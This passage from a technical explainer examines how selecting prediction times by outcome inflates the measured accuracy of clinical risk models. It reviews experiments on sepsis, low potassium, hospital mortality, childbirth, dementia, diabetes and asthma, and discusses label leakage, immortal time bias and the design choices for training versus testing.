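Substituting z = m / √2 gives (√2 / 3) times the integral of Φ(z) from 0 to 2.12. The integral of Φ(z) is zΦ(z) + φ(z), where φ is the height of the normal curve. That expression equals 2.127 at the upper limit and 0.399 at the lower one. Multiplying the difference, 1.728, by √2 / 3 gives 0.81.

The gap is larger for an alarm threshold. An alarm that sounds when the marker exceeds 2 catches 80% of cases 12 hours before onset, but only 36% on a day chosen at random from the ten.

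#### Why weights can't repair it

A test that reads every case 12 hours before onset would produce exactly the same data for this disease and two other hypothetical ones. In one, the marker stays at its normal level until the last day and then jumps to a mean of 2.85. In the other, the mean is 2.85 for all ten days.

| Mean of the marker in cases | AUROC 12 hours before onset | AUROC on a random day of the ten |
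|---|---|---|
| Rises evenly over ten days | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Normal until the last day, then 2.85 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| 2.85 on all ten days | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Since the data are identical, a researcher cannot use weights, a statistical model or a larger sample to determine which of the three figures in the last column is right. Weights could in principle turn the last day's readings into a sample of all ten days, but calculating them requires knowing how the marker behaves on the missing days. Yuan and colleagues reach the same conclusion about machine learning methods, writing that even with perfect measurement and modelling, the path to the disease "would still be unobserved".

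*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) defines the two kinds of distortion that machine learning researchers usually know how to correct. In *label shift*, the share of cases changes but the mix of inputs among cases and among controls does not. Choosing patients by outcome is an example. In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the risk for any given inputs does not. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) proves that selecting rows produces covariate shift only if, among rows with the same inputs, selection does not depend on the outcome. Counting back fails this condition, as in the example of Ruth Hale and the patient whose record matched hers. The paper notes that, for selection in general, correcting the risks requires information about the rows left out, including their outcomes.

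Hospital databases usually contain the missing moments, so researchers can go back and include them. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2019) make a similar point about research on drug side effects in *A plea to stop using the case-control design in retrospective database studies*. Epidemiologists adopted the case-control design because collecting data on each person was expensive, but a database already contains everyone's data.

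Stored blood may not include samples from the missing moments. The PRoBE design deals with this by collecting samples from a whole cohort before anyone knows the outcomes, and choosing cases and controls afterwards. Because the samples come first, the outcome determines which patients are selected but not when their blood is drawn. *Dysbiosis of the Salivary Microbiome Is Associated With Non-smoking Female Lung Cancer* cites PRoBE as the basis of its design, but it recruited women who already had a diagnosis, so their saliva was collected after the outcome was known.

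### How the choice of moments raises a score

Several separate mechanisms can raise a score, and a single test set may contain all of them.

#### Cases at their sickest

The marker example isolates this mechanism. CA125, a blood protein doctors use to look for ovarian cancer, is a real counterpart. According to *Ovarian cancer screening*, researchers compared 35 markers in stored blood from 118 women, taken within six months before their diagnosis, and from 951 controls of similar age. CA125 did best, with a sensitivity of 86%. Every marker did worse in blood taken more than six months before diagnosis. A screening clinic can't test only women within six months of a diagnosis, so it should expect to find fewer than 86% of the women who will develop the disease.

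#### Controls at their healthiest

Many researchers place a control's index time near discharge, when the patient has recovered. Suppose the marker has a mean of −1 in controls who are about to go home. Measuring it 12 hours before onset in cases and just before discharge in controls gives an AUROC of 0.997. The share of case-control pairs that the marker ranks in the wrong order falls from 2.2% to 0.3%, although the marker itself is no better.

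The review *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* describes how Futoma and colleagues first compared patients at the onset of sepsis with controls at discharge. When they later moved the controls' index times to an earlier point in the stay, performance dropped drastically, and they concluded that the original task "would be too easy". Of the 22 studies in the review, 16 did not report how they chose the controls' index times.

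Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, using a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive care records from Boston. The model's risk estimates for controls fell markedly as discharge approached. The researchers first ran the model six hours before onset for cases and six hours before the end of the record for controls. Then they gave each control a stand-in onset, set the same number of hours after admission as the real onset of a randomly chosen case. This change alone lowered the AUROC by 0.14, or by 0.06 when they scored every hour of each stay instead of a single hour.

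A test set should still include the hours just before discharge if the model will run then. For that reason, Do and colleagues prefer to keep those hours, and they score every hour up to discharge. The distortion comes from using those hours to represent the whole stay.

#### Inputs that work as a clock

A model may identify cases without any sign of disease if its inputs show how the researchers chose the index time. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, describe data in which a case's record stops at the onset of sepsis and a control's runs until discharge. Time since admission then helps to distinguish cases from controls, as does any event typical of the end of a stay, such as taking a patient off a ventilator.

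Record length can be a strong clue to the outcome. In the intensive care data used in *MGP-AttTCN* (Rosnati and Fortuin, 2021), half of the patients with sepsis developed it within 3.4 hours of admission, while controls stayed much longer, so classifying every short record as a case would have worked well. Rosnati and Fortuin removed this clue by cutting each control's record to the length of a case's.

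A similar problem in research on drug effects is called *time-window bias*. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* gives the example of a study in which statins, which lower cholesterol, seemed to protect against lung cancer. The researchers counted statin use only up to diagnosis in cases but over a longer period in controls. Controls had more time to take a statin, so more of them had taken one.

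*Unveiling the gap in heart failure*, a recent Brazilian study, shows how easily such a difference can enter a careful design. It used 10,000 people diagnosed with heart failure in 2022 and 9,995 people without it. Sampling the two groups in nearly equal numbers does not bias AUROC. All inputs came from 2018 to 2021, and the researchers removed everything from the 12 months before each case's diagnosis to exclude signs that doctors already suspected the disease. If the controls' records ran to the end of 2021, someone diagnosed in January 2022 had almost a year less of recent data than a control, and a model could have learned that a lack of records from 2021 indicated heart failure.

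A model can also infer the outcome from the calendar date. Suppose it predicts heart attacks within five years, and the records end in 2026. A patient seen in 2024 who has a heart attack in 2025 counts as a case. A patient seen in 2024 who stays well can't count as a control until 2029, so the test set excludes that patient. Every remaining patient from 2024 is therefore a case. In simulations, *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026) found that AUROC rose as the date became easier to work out from the inputs, even when the date had no effect on risk. Longer prediction windows made the problem worse.

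#### A missing middle

Patients go from healthy to sick over days. A test that compares cases 12 hours before onset with controls who never fall ill leaves out the days in between, when the marker is already high but the right answer is still "not yet".

The rising marker example shows the effect, with an alarm at any value above 2. Of 1,000 patients, 100 develop the disease after ten days, and the other 900 stay for ten days without developing it. The first column of figures uses one reading per patient. The other two use daily readings, each with a different prediction window.

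| Measure | Cases 12 hours before onset, controls once | Every day: onset within 1 day? | Every day: onset within 10 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 80 | 80 | 358 |
| False alarms | 20 | 483 | 205 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 36% |
| PPV | 80% | 14% | 64% |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

With a one-day window, the cases' first nine days supply 900 difficult negative rows. AUROC barely changes because the controls supply 9,000 easy negative rows, but PPV falls sharply.

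Some test sets leave out a middle range of a measurement's values instead of a middle period of time. The Hypotension Prediction Index, an alarm used during surgery, is the subject of a dispute about such a gap in blood pressure values.

#### False alarms that nobody counts

Of the 483 false alarms in the table, 205 come from controls and 278 from cases on days that were too early. The test with one reading per patient has 20 false alarms because it includes only one reading from each control and none from cases on early days.

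Correcting for how common the outcome is doesn't solve this. Onset follows within a day in 1% of the daily rows, but cases make up 10% of the smaller test set. Counting each control 11 times restores the right share and lowers the PPV from 80% to 26%. This is still higher than the real PPV of 14%, because the smaller set leaves out the 278 alarms on the cases' early days.

Yuan and colleagues describe the same failure in heart disease. Suppose people who will have a heart attack are at high and fairly steady risk for a year beforehand. A model trained to separate patients six months before a heart attack from healthy controls would give "six-month" warnings to many people whose heart attacks were more than six months away.

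A test with one prediction per patient can't measure how often a model raises false alarms, which largely determines whether nurses will tolerate it. Do and colleagues set their model to detect 80% of the positive hours and let it raise an alarm as often as every hour. Patients without sepsis set off 0.25 alarms an hour (six a day) in the Boston data, and 0.55 an hour (13 a day) in intensive care units in Berlin, where the researchers also tried the model. Silencing each patient's alarm for four hours after it sounded cut these rates to 0.06 and 0.14 an hour.

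### When the bias is small or reversed

Counting back does little harm if cases look the same throughout the period in which the model will run. A genotype meets this condition, as does the marker that stays at 2.85 for all ten days. Counting back is also fairly safe in a short illness whose whole course fits within the observation window, as in Henry Whitehead's cholera inquiry.

Researchers can also count back from the end of a stay in a way that covers the whole stay. Sherman and colleagues did this to predict death in hospital, making a prediction at every 24-hour step from the end of each stay back to its beginning. The AUROC was slightly lower when they tested on these rows than when they tested on rows counted forward from admission, but chance could explain the difference.

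Choosing moments by outcome can also lower the AUROC. In Berlin, Do and colleagues' model had an AUROC of 0.61 when they ran it once, six hours before onset, and 0.67 when they scored every hour with a six-hour prediction window. One likely reason is that the single prediction falls at the far edge of the window, where sepsis is hardest to detect, while hourly scoring includes positive rows from one to six hours before onset. The rising marker also has a lower AUROC when every case is read exactly ten days before onset (0.50) than when it is read on a random day (0.81).

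In the Boston data, counting back six hours from onset gave a slightly higher AUROC than hourly scoring, apparently because the healthy controls raised the score more than the harder cases lowered it. In the Berlin data, the controls had little effect, since giving them stand-in onsets hardly changed the result. A reader who knows only that a study counted back from onset therefore can't be sure whether its score is too high or too low.

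Some studies keep only the highest score from each patient's stay, and this can also make a model look worse than it is. A longer record gives more chances of a high score by luck, and controls' records continue until discharge while cases' records stop at onset. When Do and colleagues shortened the controls' records to match, the AUROC under this method rose by 0.04 in Boston and 0.08 in Berlin.

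### Errors that look similar

Three other problems also produce scores that a model can't match in use. They have different causes and need different remedies.

#### Inputs recorded after the outcome

In *label leakage*, the inputs contain information that staff recorded only after the outcome, or after it had become obvious. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted death in hospital using only billing diagnostic codes, which hospitals finalise after discharge, and achieved an AUROC of 0.976. The most informative codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. The researchers also reviewed 92 published studies that predicted an outcome of the same hospital stay and found that 37 had used such codes.

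The remedy is to remove any input that was not yet in the system at the index time, but this would not fix Hale's row for hour 68. Conversely, a model that runs 12 hours after every admission has a sound index rule, but it will still use information from the future if one of its inputs is a code that someone entered a week later.

#### Immortal time

Immortal time bias affects studies of whether a treatment works. *Data Challenges for Externally Controlled Trials* defines immortal time as a stretch of follow-up in which the outcome can't occur. Suppose 200 people join a waiting list for a heart transplant. Half of them die during the first month, after two weeks on average, before any heart becomes available. Of the 100 survivors, 50 receive a transplant, but the operation is useless and all 100 die a year after joining the list.

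A researcher who counts survival from the day patients joined will find that transplant patients lived for 12 months on average and the others for 4.3. The operation seems to work because patients had to survive a month before they could receive it. *Causal thinking for decision making on Electronic Health Records* (2023) explains that the treated group is skewed towards patients who were still alive when treatment began. The remedy is to start counting survival for both groups when doctors could have chosen either option.

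Immortal time and outcome-dependent indexing both involve sorting patients by something that happens later, but immortal time distorts the estimated effect of a treatment, while outcome-dependent indexing distorts the estimated accuracy of a prediction. The two can overlap. For example, if a test set excludes stays shorter than 24 hours, the first day becomes immortal time because no included patient could have died during it.

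#### A change of hospital

A model can also fail because a new hospital's patients, equipment or practices differ from those at the hospital where it was trained. Researchers call this difference *distribution shift*. Lasko and colleagues trace the problem to 1961, when one of the first computer models for diagnosis failed on data from elsewhere. The original test may have been sound for the original hospital.

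Do and colleagues' study contains both problems, and its design separates them. With the same hourly scoring in both places, the AUROC fell from 0.84 in Boston to 0.67 in Berlin. The higher rate of sepsis in Berlin can't by itself change an AUROC. The researchers suggest that patients, record-keeping and the working definition of sepsis differed, and propose retraining the model on local data. The AUROC fell further, to 0.61, when the index rule changed while the model and the hospital stayed the same. Retraining would not make the 0.67 and the 0.61 measure the same thing.

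## Experiments that train and test with different index rules

Do and colleagues changed the test set's index rule but kept the same trained model. Developers who count back from the outcome usually do so for their training rows too, which may separately harm the model. A model trained only on data from 12 hours before sepsis, or from just before patients went home, may have learned too little about the rest of the stay. Researchers can separate the two effects by training one model under each index rule and testing both on rows that a live system could have produced. Three studies published between 2018 and 2021 did this, and others have since compared the designs on more diseases.

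### Low potassium in intensive care

Sherman and colleagues tried to predict low potassium in the blood. They used MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston intensive care records that Do and colleagues worked with, and kept the 49,354 adult admissions with at least one potassium test. At each index time, the model estimated whether potassium would be below 3.5 mmol/L within the next 12 hours. A doctor who trusted the prediction could skip a blood test. The model was a linear support vector machine, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score.

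Under one index rule, the model ran every 12 hours, starting 12 hours after admission. Under the other, it ran 12 hours before each potassium test. The table gives the average AUROC over 100 random splits of the data.

| | Tested 12 hours before each potassium test | Tested every 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 12 hours before each potassium test | 0.897 | 0.740 |
| Trained every 12 hours | not reported | 0.829 |

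The model trained on count-back rows had an AUROC of 0.897 on a count-back test and 0.740 on the realistic test, so the count-back test overstated its AUROC by 0.157. The model trained on rows taken every 12 hours scored 0.829 on the realistic test, so training on count-back rows instead lowered AUROC by 0.089. If each model had been reported only on its own kind of test, the count-back model would have looked better, at 0.897 against 0.829, even though it was worse on the realistic test.

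#### Copied answers

A test set with a row every 12 hours needs an outcome label every 12 hours, but hospitals measure a patient's potassium only when someone orders a test. When there was no result at the time they needed one, Sherman and colleagues used the latest result before it.

Ruth Hale, the invented patient with the broken hip, had blood tests at hours 21 and 45. For a prediction at hour 24, the window ends at hour 36, so the label is her result from hour 21, which is already in her record when the prediction is made. That result is probably also one of the model's inputs, since these included the laboratory tests present in at least 5% of admissions.

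Such labels must be common. The 12-hourly data have 2,831,268 rows, but the patients had only about 650,000 potassium results, so at least 77% of the labels repeat a result that another row uses. If the rows are 12 hours apart, the result in every repeat was known before the model ran. That spacing is doubtful, however, because the data average 57 rows per stay, which would mean almost 29 days of 12-hourly predictions, while the paper's mortality data average ten daily predictions per stay. If the rows are closer together, the result would have been known beforehand in fewer of the repeats.

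Copying very likely inflates the 0.829, because a model can do well on these rows by repeating the last result. It may also exaggerate how much count-back training hurts performance. Every label in the count-back rows was a fresh result, so relying on the previous value would have helped a model less during training. Sherman and colleagues give no scores for fresh results alone, so we can't tell how much of the 0.089 comes from index times and how much from copied labels.

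#### An earlier prediction that beat a later one

Sherman and colleagues also trained and tested a model at the moment of each potassium order. Every label was fresh, and the AUROC was only 0.738. They attribute the low score to the suspicions that lead doctors to order tests. They warn that the score isn't directly comparable with the 0.829, because the rows differ.

Doctors' suspicions can't explain why 0.738 is so far below 0.897. The count-back rows cover almost the same potassium results (644,371, compared with 649,949 at the time of ordering), and the model had to predict each one 12 hours earlier, which should have lowered its score.

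One possible reason, which the paper does not discuss, is the daily blood round. Hale's test at hour 45 was at 5 am on Wednesday, and the 12 hours before it contain no blood results. At 5 pm on Tuesday, 12 hours before that test, the observation window still reaches back to Tuesday's 5 am test. Counting back 12 hours from a routine morning test therefore tends to put the previous day's potassium result just inside the window. If this is what happened, part of the 0.897 came from how the hospital's timetable happens to line up with a 12-hour window. A live system could time its predictions this way for routine tests, which staff know about in advance, but not for the extra tests that doctors order when they are worried.

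### Death in intensive care

The mortality experiment in the same paper needs no copied labels, because a hospital always knows whether its patients are alive. With one prediction per stay, both index rules give 49,909 rows and 5,244 deaths, so both models train on the same amount of data. The model trained and tested on rows indexed 24 hours before death or discharge had an AUROC of 0.963. Sherman and colleagues report that the same model did significantly worse on rows indexed 12 hours after admission, and they show the lower score in a bar chart.

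The paper's abstract gives different figures for predicting mortality, 0.831 with count-back training and 0.882 with admission-based training, both on a realistic test. These appear to come from a separate experiment in which each model made a prediction every day, because later tables list 0.882 for a model that makes repeated predictions. Subtracting 0.831 from 0.963 would therefore mix two experiments.

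In the daily version, described in the previous section, the count-back rows covered the whole stay and were no easier to test on than rows counted forward from admission. Sherman and colleagues suspect that the 0.963 was so high because the test that produced it used only the end of each stay.

The gap of 0.051 between the two daily models is harder to explain. The count-back data had 476,170 rows and the admission-based data had 504,147. Both covered nearly the same days of the same stays and differed only in the hour at which each day's row fell. The paper gives no specific reason why this difference should affect training so much.

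The daily scores also depend on an unusual way of counting. Sherman and colleagues treated a patient as flagged if any daily score passed the threshold, so each patient counted once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises a similar method. In that method, the score for a case is the highest one in a limited period before sepsis, while a control's score can come from any point in the stay. This leaves out early false alarms in cases, and the resulting AUROC does not correspond to any clinical question.

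This criticism applies less to the mortality experiment. Its outcome was death at any later point in the stay, so an early alarm in a patient who eventually died counted as correct. Patients who died and survivors also had similar numbers of chances to set off an alarm, with about 11 daily rows for each patient who died and 10 for each survivor.

Sherman and colleagues trained a model only on rows from 12 hours after admission, an index rule that any hospital could follow, and tested it throughout the stay. Its AUROC was 0.821, no better than the 0.831 of the model trained on rows counted back from death or discharge. Although nobody used outcomes to choose the training rows, they all came from the first day of each stay, so the model was poorly suited to predictions on later days.

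### Childbirth

Yuan and colleagues studied childbirth, an outcome whose course is well known. Using American insurance claims from 2015, they picked 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December and matched them by age and postcode to 30,000 women who did not give birth that year. The models used one month of each woman's diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions.

In the case-control design, that month was three months before delivery, or three months before a matched date for controls. In the cohort design, it was January for everyone, and the model had to predict who would give birth during the rest of the year. Each woman had rows in both designs, so changing the index rule did not change the mix of women.

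| Training rows | Test rows | AUROC, relative to the other designs |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before delivery | Three months before delivery | highest |
| Three months before delivery | January | lowest |
| January | January | in between |

A simple calculation shows why even a perfect detector of pregnancy would lose ground in January. Three months before delivery, every case is pregnant, and the detector ranks all of them above all the controls, for an AUROC of 1. In January, women who will deliver between February and September are already pregnant. Those who will deliver between October and December are not, or only just. If births are spread evenly over the 11 months, the detector gets 8/11 of the cases right and can only guess about the other 3/11:

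AUROC = 8/11 + (3/11 × 1/2) = 0.86.

Real claims would give a lower figure, because a pregnancy may leave no trace in them for the first weeks.

The training data for the January model contained the same difficulty, so that model learned to make uncertain predictions for women with late deliveries. The case-control model was trained on records from three months before delivery, when every case was already pregnant, so it classed many of these women as controls with high confidence. Yuan and colleagues attribute much of the collapse to these false negatives. The case-control model had probably also learned little about early pregnancy, when women have different appointments and tests than in the sixth month.

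The researchers ran the experiment with a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, which reads a woman's claims in order. The neural network did better than the logistic regression when both training and test rows came from three months before delivery, but worse when they tested the same models on January records. A team that used the case-control test to choose between the two would have deployed the wrong model.

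Childbirth is an extreme example, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, because pregnancy begins abruptly and greatly changes the records. They chose it to show how bad the consequences can be, so the size of the collapse can't be used to estimate the effect for a disease that develops slowly.

A reasonable objection to the comparison is that the case-control model was trained to identify women about three months from delivery, while the January test included deliveries up to 11 months away. A woman who is not yet pregnant will almost certainly not give birth in three months, so a low score for her is correct as a prediction for three months ahead, even if she gives birth later in the year. But papers that use this design tend to describe such a model as predicting an event "three months in advance", like the six-month heart attack warnings in the previous section.

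### Death within a year of admission

Major, Jethani and Aphinyanaphongs (2020), in *Estimating real-world performance of a predictive model*, compared index rules on the task of predicting who will die or enter a hospice within a year. Hospitals often offer palliative care, which aims at comfort rather than cure, only in a patient's last weeks. A prediction at admission could prompt staff to raise the subject sooner.

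The researchers built their models on admissions to one hospital between 2013 and 2016, and held back those from 2017 to simulate live use. The backwards design, which followed a published palliative care model, used one admission per patient. For patients who died, this was the admission nearest to 12 months before death, and for everyone else it was the one nearest to 12 months before their last record. The forwards design looked ahead from each admission, so patients admitted more than once contributed several rows. Both models were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

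Each model had its own two test sets, built with the same design as its training data, one of randomly chosen patients and one of new patients from 2016. Both models were then tested on the same 17,868 admissions from 2017.

| Test | AUROC, backwards | AUROC, forwards | Precision-recall area, backwards | Precision-recall area, forwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation in the training data | 0.899 | 0.904 | 0.407 | 0.487 |
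| Own test set, random patients | 0.895 | 0.905 | 0.459 | 0.450 |
| Own test set, 2016 patients | 0.854 | 0.903 | 0.293 | 0.469 |
| 2017 admissions | 0.832 | 0.883 | 0.416 | 0.565 |

The two models had almost the same AUROC on randomly chosen patients and in cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the training data as a small test. On data from 2017, the forwards model's AUROC was 0.051 higher.

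#### More data as a rival explanation

The 0.051 can't be credited to the choice of moments alone, because the forwards model also had more training data. The forwards design kept 92,148 admissions and the backwards design 23,579. In the training sets, the forwards model had 4.7 times as many admissions and 6.7 times as many deaths (4,913 against 732). A model usually improves when it is trained on more examples of a rare outcome, and Major and colleagues attribute the better result in 2017 to the larger sample. They could have checked the effect of sample size by training another forwards model on a random subset with only 732 deaths, but they report no such comparison.

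The distinction matters less to someone deciding how to build a model, because the backwards design itself excluded three quarters of the admissions. A team that adopts the design also gets the small sample.

Sample size also can't explain why the backwards model's AUROC fell from 0.895 on random patients to 0.832 in 2017, because both results come from one model with one training set. Some of the fall is due to the passage of time, since the forwards model lost 0.022 over the same change of test. The backwards test seems to have added the remaining 0.041 or so to the AUROC.

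The potassium experiment has a similar imbalance, with 4.4 times as many rows in the 12-hourly data. This probably matters less, because even the smaller training set had nearly half a million rows to fit a simple linear model. The daily mortality data had no such imbalance, and count-back training still reduced performance by 0.051.

#### A clue in the calendar

The backwards test overstated performance much less on the new patients from 2016 than on random patients. Its AUROC of 0.854 was only 0.022 above the 2017 figure, while the forwards test was 0.020 above. The backwards estimate is rough because it rests on only 348 deaths. Differences in admission dates may explain why the result on random patients was so inflated. The backwards design chose deaths evenly across the four years, but it chose survivors by their last contact with the hospital, which was more often recent, so their admissions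 clustered towards the end of the period. Any change in record-keeping over those years could then help a model separate the two groups, though less so in a test confined to 2016.

*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* measured a stronger version of the same effect. The AUROC of all three AI systems rose significantly when the researchers took breast cancer cases from 2008 to 2010 and controls from 2017 to 2019, and fell when they swapped the periods.

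#### How real the 2017 admissions were

Major and colleagues excluded 39% of the hospital's 29,382 admissions in 2017 because the patients had dropped out of the records within a year, but they kept everyone known to have died. Nobody could make this exclusion at the bedside, because it depends on later records. It raised the share of deaths to 13.7%. If all the missing patients survived, the true share was 8.3%.

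The higher share of deaths is probably one reason why both models had a larger precision-recall area in 2017 than on the 2016 patients. Comparing the models is fairer than comparing the years, because both models were tested on the same 2017 admissions. The forwards model had an area of 0.565 on those admissions, and the other model had 0.416. A live system would probably have lower precision than either figure suggests.

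### Dementia and diabetes

In *Design matters in patient-level prediction*, Reps, Ryan and colleagues rebuilt two published case-control models on a large American claims database, one for dementia and one for type 2 diabetes. They also built a cohort version of each, which predicted at a doctor's visit whether the patient would develop the disease over the next three years. They tested all four models on later visits by millions of patients, to imitate a clinic that runs the model when a patient comes in.

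| Model | AUROC on its own kind of data | AUROC on later visits | Average predicted risk | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia, case-control | 0.657 | 0.560 | 23.95% | 0.84% |
| Dementia, cohort | 0.944 | 0.897 | 0.70% | 0.84% |
| Diabetes, case-control | 0.833 | 0.733 | 7.7% | 2.8% |
| Diabetes, cohort | 0.742 | 0.727 | 1.6% | 2.8% |

The dementia result is weaker evidence against case-control training than it looks, because it comes mainly from matching on age and has little to do with the timing of the rows. The original researchers had matched each case to controls of the same age and sex, so age could not help tell cases from controls, and the model left it out. Age is the most obvious predictor of dementia, so without it the model was nearly useless on a population that included both 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds.

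Reps and colleagues also scored the models within five-year age groups, where a patient's age hardly helps prediction. For people aged 65 to 69, the cohort model had an AUROC of 0.689 and the case-control model 0.661. For those aged 80 to 84, the AUROCs were 0.631 and 0.629. The gap was wider among younger adults, few of whom develop dementia. The case-control model's original AUROC of 0.657 therefore fairly described how well it ranked older people of similar age, but a clinic would not use the model for that purpose.

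In the diabetes study, the researchers matched patients by location and length of enrolment, and both models could use age. The case-control test overstated the AUROC by 0.100, but the case-control model did as well on later visits as the cohort model (0.733 against 0.727). The case-control model's inputs included data up to the day before diagnosis, and it used sugar in the urine as a predictor, which may be a symptom of diabetes that a patient already has. This did not visibly worsen its ranking of patients in the realistic test.

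Reps and colleagues point out that both models had already been published, so they may come from tasks where the case-control design works unusually well. The designs also differed in how far back the inputs went, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the index time.

### Asthma attacks

A newer comparison, *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations* (Xie, Puttock and colleagues, 2026), used records from Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, to predict serious attacks in adults with mild asthma. Its model was a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models. The comparison lacks the combination of training and test index rules that would be most useful.

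In the cohort data, each patient's index time was a randomly chosen asthma visit, and the model predicted an attack within the next year, excluding the first 30 days. In the case-control data, the inputs for cases ran up to the attack, and the inputs for controls ran up to the date of another patient's attack. The AUROC was 0.70 for the cohort model and 0.85 for the case-control model. Of the highest-scoring fifth of patients, 14% had an attack in the cohort test and 64% in the case-control test. Some of that difference arises because attacks followed 6.5% of the cohort rows but 22% of the case-control rows.

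Xie and colleagues conclude that study design strongly influences how a model behaves. Their experiment can't quite support this, because they tested each model only on data from its own study design. The gap of 0.15 combines the effect of easier test rows with any effect of the training rows on the model. The case-control model might do better or much worse than the cohort model at an ordinary asthma visit.

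Some label information may also have leaked into the inputs. According to the methods, the inputs included everything recorded up to and on the reference date. If that applied to cases on the day of the attack, the inputs could have contained the steroid prescription that helped to define the attack. However, no single input achieved an AUROC above 0.72, which suggests that none of them directly revealed the label.

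The researchers also tested their models on Kaiser patients in Oregon and Washington, after training them in Southern California. The case-control model again scored 0.85 and the cohort model 0.71. The case-control score held up in a new population, which is normally a demanding check, but the researchers had applied the same index rule in both places. Successful external validation therefore doesn't show that a study chose its index times properly.

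### What training data may use

The table collects the AUROCs from these experiments. "By outcome" means that the researchers used the outcome or its timing to choose the rows.

| Task | Trained and tested by outcome | Trained by outcome, realistic test | Trained without outcome, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low potassium | 0.897 | 0.740 | 0.829 |
| Death in intensive care, daily predictions | shown only in a chart | 0.831 | 0.882 |
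| Death within a year | 0.895 | 0.832 | 0.883 |
| Dementia | 0.657 | 0.560 | 0.897 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.833 | 0.733 | 0.727 |
| Asthma attack | 0.85 | not tested | 0.70 |

In all four rows where the same model was scored on both kinds of test, it scored 0.06 to 0.16 lower on the realistic test. The choice of training data had a much less consistent effect. Choosing training examples by outcome lowered the score by 0.05 to 0.09 in three tasks but did not lower it in diabetes, and the very large drop in dementia came from matching by age.

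Training and testing can reasonably follow different index rules, because a test can give a sound estimate of a model's average error however the model was trained. The test rows must match the rows the model will be used on, and no test patient can have influenced the model. The developers may have trained it on rows indexed by counting back from death, on a tenth of the controls or on synthetic patients. If that training made the model less accurate, the estimated error will be higher.

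Developers also know the outcomes when they train a model, so they can count back from Hale's sepsis to create a training row at hour 68 without falsely assuming that a nurse could know when it would occur. The only testing requirement that also applies to training is that the model use inputs that will be in the record when it runs, because it can't work if it learns to depend on anything else.

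Training on rows like those the model will be used on is still the sensible starting point, because training reduces error on the training rows. A model trained only on the last day of each stay is not optimized for predictions on the third day. The hour-12 intensive care model (AUROC 0.821) had the same problem, even though its index rule was admissible.

#### Giving each patient equal weight

Sherman and colleagues improved performance in one experiment by departing from the natural mix. To stop long stays from dominating the daily training data, they drew six rows at random, with replacement, from each patient's stay. The AUROC on the realistic test rose from 0.882 to 0.900.

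This sampling is acceptable in training even though nobody could carry it out live. The gain is hard to attribute to more data, since keeping six rows per patient makes the training set about 40% smaller. It may come partly from the scoring, because the test and the new training set both gave every patient equal weight. A hospital that cares about the accuracy of each daily prediction might therefore see a smaller improvement.

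#### Covering the whole course of a disease

When an outcome is rare, developers may want to use every case and only some of the controls. Yuan and colleagues suggest ways to do this without showing the model only the last stage, including the random look-back described earlier. In the childbirth data, January is one to 11 months before the deliveries, so drawing a random look-back from that range would give the model some cases who were six months pregnant and others who had not yet conceived.

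They also suggest sampling person-time. The researcher takes several windows from different points in each case's record, rather than just one, and weights them by how common they are. A woman who gives birth in December might supply a row for each month of the year, only some of them from her pregnancy. This uses more of each record and gives the model examples of the same person at low risk in one month and high risk in another.

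#### Choosing the inputs

Developers can also use matched cases and controls to choose a model's inputs. *Identification of patients at risk for pancreatic cancer in a 3-year timeframe* describes a model built this way at New York University. The researchers compared 1,923 patients who had pancreatic cancer with 7,728 matched controls and identified 73 diagnosis codes and five laboratory values associated with the disease. They then trained the model on 527,027 patients last seen by 2015 and tested it on 469,357 new patients seen after that. The procedure is sound if none of the test patients were among the matched cases and controls, because otherwise their outcomes would have helped to choose the inputs.

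The asthma study offers some support for this use of case-control data. Xie and colleagues ranked the inputs by how well each one predicted attacks on its own, and the leading inputs were largely the same in both designs. Inhalers, steroids and body mass index ranked near the top in both. The researchers suggest using case-control data early in development, when finding useful inputs matters more than estimating risks accurately.

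#### Correcting the risks

In the dementia data, cases were 24% of the case-control training set but 0.84% of the later patients, so the average predicted risk was about 28 times too high. Reps and colleagues advise developers to use a cohort design wherever the database allows it. Anyone who trains a model on case-control data should test it on a cohort and recalibrate it, which means adjusting its predicted risks to match observed rates.

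If the true share of patients who develop dementia within three years (0.84%) is known, the intercept correction from the previous section lowers a predicted risk of 23.95% to 0.85%. But a developer would have to estimate that share from older records, and in the earlier cohort it was only 0.41%. Using that figure would give risks about half as high as they should be. The correction also leaves the AUROC at 0.560, since it can't put age back into the model.

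#### Decisions that count as tests

Developers may use outcomes to choose index times only for the rows from which a model learns its weights. Before the final test, they also compare types of model, choose settings and pick an alarm threshold, often based on scores. These scores are meant to estimate how the model will perform in use, so the rows used to compute them need index times that a live system could have chosen.

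The childbirth experiment shows that a case-control test can lead developers to choose the wrong model. The neural network did better on that test, but the logistic regression did better on the January test. Cross-validation can cause the same problem without the developer noticing, because if every training row comes from 12 hours before an event, so does every row set aside to compare settings. Developers can avoid this by making these comparisons on a separate group of patients, with index times chosen as they will be on the ward, and by leaving the final test set untouched until the model is finished.

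Alarm thresholds are especially unreliable. Major and colleagues chose eight thresholds on each test set, targeting precisions between 20% and 90%, and then applied them to the 2017 admissions. The backwards model's precision and recall both changed drastically, and it did better or worse than expected depending on the target precision. The forwards model usually did better than expected, perhaps partly because deaths were more common among the 2017 admissions.

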